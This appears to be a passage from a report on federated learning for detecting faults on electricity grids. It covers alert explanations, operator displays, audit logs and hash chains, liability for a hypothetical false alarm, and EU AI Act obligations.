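Suppose that, under the rules, high humidity and a rapid flicker indicate a salt fault. The score is high if both measurements have high SHAP values and both pushed the model towards "salt fault", and low if SHAP attributes the prediction to the line current instead. ExCYDER marks alerts that score at least 50% as "verified" and sends the rest for further review.

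In a simulation with 121 alerts, the average score was 44.6%, and the system verified 66 of the alerts (54.5%). Calculating the SHAP values took only 14.5 milliseconds per alert, but the system sends alerts for verification in batches every 60 seconds, so an operator with ten seconds to respond would often have to act before seeing the result.

The bigger problem is that an "unverified" alert may be no more likely to be wrong than a verified one. Popoola and colleagues report that the detector is more than 98% accurate. If that held for the 250 samples in the simulation, the detector made at most five mistakes, so at least 50 of the 55 unverified alerts were correct. They do not report whether unverified alerts were wrong more often than verified ones, so the mark could lead operators to ignore genuine attacks. It could also make them too confident in verified alerts, because the rules and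 the SHAP values describe the same model and can agree even when it is wrong. Popoola and colleagues say the system enhances analysts' trust, but they report no test with analysts. The utilities could not apply this check directly to an averaged neural network, because it has no such rules to compare.

An older approach gives the whole model a single grade. *FederatedTrust* (Sánchez Sánchez, Huertas Celdrán and colleagues, 2023) calculates this grade from more than 30 measures under six headings: privacy, robustness, fairness, explainability, accountability and the design of the federation. The measures include how much accuracy varies between clients, how complete the documentation is and how many clients take part. Drawing up such a list is useful because it forces a federation to look for evidence it may not have.

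Combining the list into one number removes much of the information an operator needs. If the six headings counted equally and a model scored 0.9 on five of them but 0.2 on fairness, its overall score would be 0.78. That looks acceptable, but the low fairness score might mean that the model fails at Coast. The overall score is also the same for every alarm, so it cannot help anyone decide which labels to reject. Sánchez Sánchez and colleagues tested how the score responded to different federated set-ups, using handwritten digits and data on attacks against connected devices. Those experiments don't show whether a high score should make an operator more willing to cut off a line. The trust scores in FAIR-O's dashboard have the same limitation.

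### What an operator can use in seconds

*Trusting the Tool* summarises research which found that explanations are most likely to reduce over-reliance when checking the output is easier than solving the problem alone. This favours evidence that the operator can compare directly with the grid. When the model reports a line fault, the currents at the two ends of the line are probably more useful than a ranking of 27 measurements, because the operator can see at once whether the currents differ.

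A display for Coast's operator could show that comparison beside the label, along with any other labels in the conformal prediction set and a warning if the measurements are outside Coast's normal range. It could also show the model's local record, for instance that repair crews confirmed 31 of the last 50 salt-fault labels at Coast. After an update, the display should mark that record as belonging to the previous version. These choices fit the evidence, but nobody appears to have tested the combination with grid operators.

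Anything operators have to explore will take too long. Participants in Rajhans's study took 17 to 21 seconds per alert on average, and spent about seven seconds inspecting a counterfactual. Rajhans recommends showing a little information at a glance and more on request. Software can also choose which information to show first. In a user study of *ContextBuddy* (2025), which suggests relevant context for security alerts, participants' accuracy rose by 21.1% and their time per task fell by 24%. They were not professional analysts, who may already know where to look.

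Another way to reduce over-reliance is to have people make their own decision before they see the AI's recommendation. An operator with ten seconds cannot do this for every alarm, but could do it in training or when planning the next day's repairs. For doubtful cases, Nguyen and colleagues suggest a milder version in which the operator must compare the model's output with a specific piece of evidence before confirming a response.

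Full SHAP tables, client attribution scores, training records and cryptographic proofs belong with engineers and auditors, who have time to interpret them. The operator needs only the conclusions that are relevant to the current alarm, such as a warning that this version has not passed its test at Coast. A green tick for a valid proof of training could do harm if operators took it to mean the label was right.

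The utilities could test a display in a training simulator before they install it. Engineers would replay past events with known causes, replace some of the model's labels with wrong ones, and have operators work with and without the display. They would count how often operators followed or rejected right and wrong labels. Each utility should run the test with its own operators and events, because a display that works at Inland may mislead operators at Coast. Each should also repeat part of the test after a major update.

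## Records, responsibility and the law

Suppose that in March 2028 the shared model labels a flicker at Inland as a salt fault. The operator cuts off the line and a town loses power, but the repair crew finds only a failing sensor. To find out what went wrong, an investigator needs a record of the decision and a record of the model version used to make it.

### What to write down

Gorkhali and Shrestha list what a federation of hospitals should record in every training round: the model version, the participants, the software package, the training and privacy settings, the aggregation method, the results at each site and the approval status. They also want the version of each site's data format recorded, because a site can cause an error by changing how it prepares its data. An investigator examining a single alarm also needs the input, the output, and a record of what the operator saw and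 did.

| Record | Item | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Time and place | 14 March 2028, 03:14:07, Inland, substation 12 |
| Decision | Input | 40 readings, kept at Inland; hash 5e90… |
| Decision | Model | Version 14; hash 7c1e… |
| Decision | Output | Salt fault 71%, failing sensor 24%, line fault 5%; prediction set: salt fault, failing sensor |
| Decision | Display | Warning at 03:14:08: currents at both ends agree |
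| Decision | Action | Operator 3 cut off the line at 03:14:15 |
| Decision | Outcome | Crew found a failing sensor on 16 March |
| Version 14 | Training | 300 rounds in January 2028, starting from version 13 |
| Version 14 | Clients | All five; Harbour absent from rounds 212 to 215 |
| Version 14 | Data | Each client's number of events, dataset hash and format version |
| Version 14 | Code and settings | Program hash a41b…; five passes per round, batches of 50 |
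| Version 14 | Aggregation | Weighted by number of events; no updates excluded |
| Version 14 | Privacy | No added noise; aggregator keeps encrypted updates for two years |
| Version 14 | Results per site | Inland: 95% of 1,000 events, including 3 salt faults; Coast: 84% of 200; the others: 91% to 94% |
| Version 14 | Approvals | One named engineer per utility; Inland's on 20 January |

The model's hash links the two records, so an auditor can confirm that the control room was running version 14 and then rerun the same 40 readings through that version. The results per site already suggest a problem, because three salt faults at Inland are far too few to show how well the model recognises them there.

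### AF2 and conflicting accounts

Such a record is of little use if someone can secretly rewrite it after an accident. *Towards an Accountable and Reproducible Federated Learning* (Baracaldo, Anwar and colleagues, 2022) proposed a framework called AF2 to prevent this. Each party makes claims about what it did, signs them with its own key and enters them in a ledger that nobody can alter unnoticed. The federation's organiser specifies in advance which checks a program will run on the claims. The results go into a "FactSheet", a summary in which an auditor can open the evidence behind each check.

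The claims cover the set-up, the preparation of the data, the training and any later changes to the model. During training, both sides record each exchange:

1. The aggregator logs the model it sends to Coast.
2. Coast logs the model it receives.
3. Coast logs its training program, its settings, the hash of its data and the update it returns.
4. The aggregator logs the updates it combined and the new global model.

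If Coast's update in step 3 is missing from step 4, the auditor knows in which round the two accounts diverged, but not who is lying. In the prototype, every message also passes through a cloud service that logs its own evidence, which gives the auditor a third account. The utilities could also sign their updates so that the aggregator could not substitute a forged one.

Baracaldo and colleagues built the prototype for German cities that wanted to sort suggestions from citizens without sharing the texts. In the sample log, one party attests that it has 703 training texts, and the aggregator attests that it selected update number 4 in round 5. The aggregation rule was Krum, which in its basic form keeps only the update closest to the others, so the log would show that a single party supplied the whole model in that round. Another sample entry names the aggregation rule where it should name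 the data-handling program, which is probably a mistake in the paper.

The paper does not report the overhead of this logging or any test in which a party misbehaves. The aggregator also has to log each client's update, which it cannot do under secure aggregation.

### Snapshots and chained hashes

Gu, Naraparaju and Zhao (2024), in *Enhancing Data Provenance and Model Transparency in Federated Learning Systems*, put the training history in a database. After every pass over its data, a client stores its weights with the client's name, the round and the pass. It also stores a hash that depends on the previous one:

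$$h_t = H(w_t \,\|\, h_{t-1})$$

Here $w_t$ is the set of weights after step $t$, $H$ is the hash function, and the bars mean that the two items are joined before hashing. Changing an early snapshot changes every later hash. An auditor who repeats the training should get the same chain.

Gu and colleagues measured the overhead in a simulated federation. For an image network with 11 million weights, storing the snapshots roughly doubled the training time on two datasets and slowed training 13.5-fold on a third, where training was quick. Storing only the hashes added about 3% on the first two datasets and 44% on the third. The utilities could reduce this overhead considerably by taking one snapshot per client per round. At 44 megabytes per snapshot, five clients and 300 rounds would need 66 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop.

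Storing only hashes takes less space, but engineers cannot use them to restore an old version and run the false alarm through it. Graphics processors can also add the same numbers in a different order on each run, which changes the rounding and therefore the hash, so a mismatch is evidence of tampering only if the client's training is exactly repeatable. Each client also keeps its own database, so Coast could alter a snapshot and recalculate every hash after it. Sending the latest hash to the other utilities in each round would prevent this.

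Later systems address some of these weaknesses. VerifiableFL has hardware sign each step, so the auditor need not rely on the client's own account, and FAIR-O adds signed reports on the state of each site's data. In July 2026, Gorkhali and Shrestha proposed using the records to decide which sites may train. Before each round, the system would check that a site's software is current, its local tests have passed and its data preparation is working. If a site kept failing, the system would pause it until someone had reviewed the problem. They have not built this system, and they cite a survey which found that researchers have paid little attention to the day-to-day running of federations.

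### Who is responsible for the failure at Inland

| Party | What the investigator must establish | Record that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Coast, as a client | Whether its labels were wrong | The dataset matching the recorded hash, compared with repair records |
| Aggregator | Whether it followed the agreed rule and reported known weaknesses | Signed updates, aggregation log, results sent to each site |
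| Inland, as the organisation that deployed the model | Whether it had enough evidence to approve the model | Local test results and the signed approval |
| Operator | Whether a usable warning arrived in time | Display log, times of actions, instructions and training |

Suppose the repair records show that 200 of Coast's "salt faults" were failing sensors. Coast supplied bad data, but the engineers still have to show that this caused the false alarm. They can correct the labels, retrain the model and check whether it now labels Inland's flicker differently. If Coast's labels were right and the same flicker means different things on the two grids, Coast should not be blamed for its data. The mistake was using one model for both grids, and everyone who agreed to that design shares responsibility.

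The aggregator may be at fault even if its arithmetic was correct. If it knew that Inland had tested only three salt faults and reported just the 95%, it withheld the most useful fact it had. If it passed on the details, the weakest step was Inland's approval.

The operator had only seven seconds between the warning and the decision, which looks bad, but operators will have learned to ignore the warning if it appears with half of all alarms. Inland also has to show that the operator knew what to do when the currents agreed and had the authority to leave the line connected. The professional association IAPP, in *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, points out that an organisational chart does not prove oversight. It asks for evidence that includes a named reviewer, a trigger for intervening and a record of what happened when the system behaved abnormally.

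In this example, Inland seems to bear the largest share of responsibility. The records can't establish who pays, because that depends on the utilities' contract and on national law.

### What the EU AI Act requires, and when

The EU's AI Act assigns duties by role. A "provider" develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A "deployer" uses a system under its own authority (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026, a marked-up copy of the law). The utilities' jointly owned service company would probably be the provider, and each utility a deployer. The Act has no separate role for a client that only contributes updates. It uses "operator" for all the companies involved, not for the person at the screen.

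The strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include safety components used in supplying electricity. The European Union's amending *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) clarified that a safety component is one that is meant to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or that would endanger them if it failed. Software meant solely to assist users or improve efficiency has no safety function. The alarm model would probably count as high-risk, since a wrong label could leave a dangerous line live, but a provider might argue that it is only a reading aid.

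As of December 2026, none of the high-risk duties described below applies. The amendment moved the start from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as critical infrastructure, and set 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, partly because the technical standards were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard, on quality management. Systems in service before the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The utilities already have a general duty to support their staff's understanding of AI.

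Once the high-risk rules apply, four duties will matter most to the utilities.

- **Logging.** The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, as Springlex's *Article 12 Record-keeping* (2024) sets out. Deployers must keep the logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months.
- **Human oversight.** Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Providers must design the system so that these people can understand its limits and override it.
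- **Accuracy.** Providers must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and state it in the instructions. The Act does not explicitly require a figure for each site, so a federation-wide average might satisfy the wording and still mislead Coast.
- **Monitoring.** Deployers must watch how the system performs, and suspend it and notify the provider and the authorities if it may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. They must report serious incidents immediately.

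A power cut is a "serious incident" if it leads to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure. A two-hour cut might not qualify, but it would if someone died because their home ventilator stopped.

Six months is a short time for a dispute between five companies, and the operating logs don't have to show which clients trained the model. The utilities should therefore keep separate records of each model version for as long as anyone could bring a claim over a decision made with it.

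### Rules written for a single provider

The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document where their training data came from, how they prepared it, and whether it is representative and free of harmful bias. The service company has never seen the utilities' data. A recital in the Act recognises methods that bring the algorithm to the data, but states that the data requirements still apply. The Act as adopted in 2024 also lets authorities demand access to the training data from the provider, which the service company could not give them.

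The obvious solution is a contract requiring each utility to run the same checks on its own data, sign the results and admit inspectors. Nobody knows yet whether a regulator would accept five signed reports in place of one examination of the whole dataset.

The amended Act allows providers and deployers to use sensitive personal data, such as health records, to detect and correct bias where strictly necessary, but no other party may receive or access the data. A hospital can therefore test a shared model on its own patients' records, but several hospitals cannot pool their records under this rule to find a bias too rare to show up at any one of them. They can probably share only counts, as FedCF does, if the counts are large enough not to identify anyone.

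Human oversight is also easier to arrange at the clients than at the aggregator. Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues found that most research on human involvement lets people influence the local models. Involving people at the server usually requires extra assumptions. In one proposal, the server generates artificial examples, people label them, and the server uses the labelled examples to adjust the global model.

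### Planned changes to a model

A federated model may change every month, so a full legal assessment of each version would be impractical. Under the AI Act, a "substantial modification" is a change the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. The utilities could therefore describe routine retraining in advance, including the program, the permitted clients and the tests each site must pass. A new version within those limits would not need a fresh assessment. Adding a sixth utility with different equipment probably would, unless the plan had covered it.

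American medical-device law has a similar arrangement called the predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will test them and what risks they bring. Once the Food and Drug Administration has authorised the plan, changes that follow it need no new application. In a federation of hospitals, the manufacturer would be promising results from data it cannot inspect, so the plan would need a test at every hospital and a rule for what happens if a test fails.

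In December 2025, the American cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners in other countries published guidance on AI in industrial control systems. It advises owners to keep people responsible for safety decisions and to make sure the plant can fail safely without the AI. The guidance is not legally binding, but a utility that ignored it would be expected to explain why after an accident.

### Keeping evidence and deleting data

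Data-protection law requires organisations to keep only the personal data they need, and only for as long as they need it, whereas an auditor would prefer to have everything. This conflict is greatest for the clients' updates.

Keeping only hashes in the shared record, and leaving the originals with their owners, avoids much of the conflict. Inland, for example, would not have to share its 40 readings. Each utility could likewise keep its own updates and publish a Pedersen commitment to each one, so that an auditor could later check the five updates against the total, even under secure aggregation. A utility can still lose or destroy the originals, so the contract should set a minimum retention period and a penalty for failing to produce them.

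Logs must be kept for at least six months unless data-protection law provides otherwise. Sensitive data used for a bias check must be deleted once the bias has been corrected or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. A hospital can keep the result of the check and its reasons for running it, but a later auditor cannot repeat the check on the same records.

Suppose Coast leaves the federation. If it only stops training, the old records remain valid and the next version lists four clients. The other utilities may keep using what the model learned from Coast, if the contract allows it. They should test whether the model still recognises salt faults after several rounds without Coast's data.

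A demand to remove Coast's past contribution is much harder to meet. Deleting its dataset and updates leaves the global model unchanged, and subtracting its last update removes only a little of its influence. The dependable method is to retrain from the last version that Coast had not influenced, which means starting from scratch if Coast took part from the first round. A company's right to demand this would normally come from the contract. A patient may have a right to erasure under data-protection law, with exceptions such as data needed for legal claims. Whether that right applies to the trained model depends largely on whether anyone could extract the patient's data from it.

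Removal can leave part of the audit trail usable. Suppose Coast deletes its weights from step 5 of Gu and colleagues' chain but keeps the hash $h_5$. Nobody can then check step 5, but an auditor can still check step 6, which needs only $w_6$ and $h_5$. If Coast mixed a secret random value into its dataset's hash, it should delete that value too.

The utilities should add a signed entry recording what Coast deleted, when and on whose authority, and which model versions had used it. They also have to decide what to do with version 14. If they delete it, nobody can run Inland's false alarm through it again, and the most direct evidence in the dispute is lost. They could finish the tests that need it before deleting it, or leave a sealed copy with an outside party for use only in legal claims. Coast might object to the sealed copy, so they should agree on one before the first training round.
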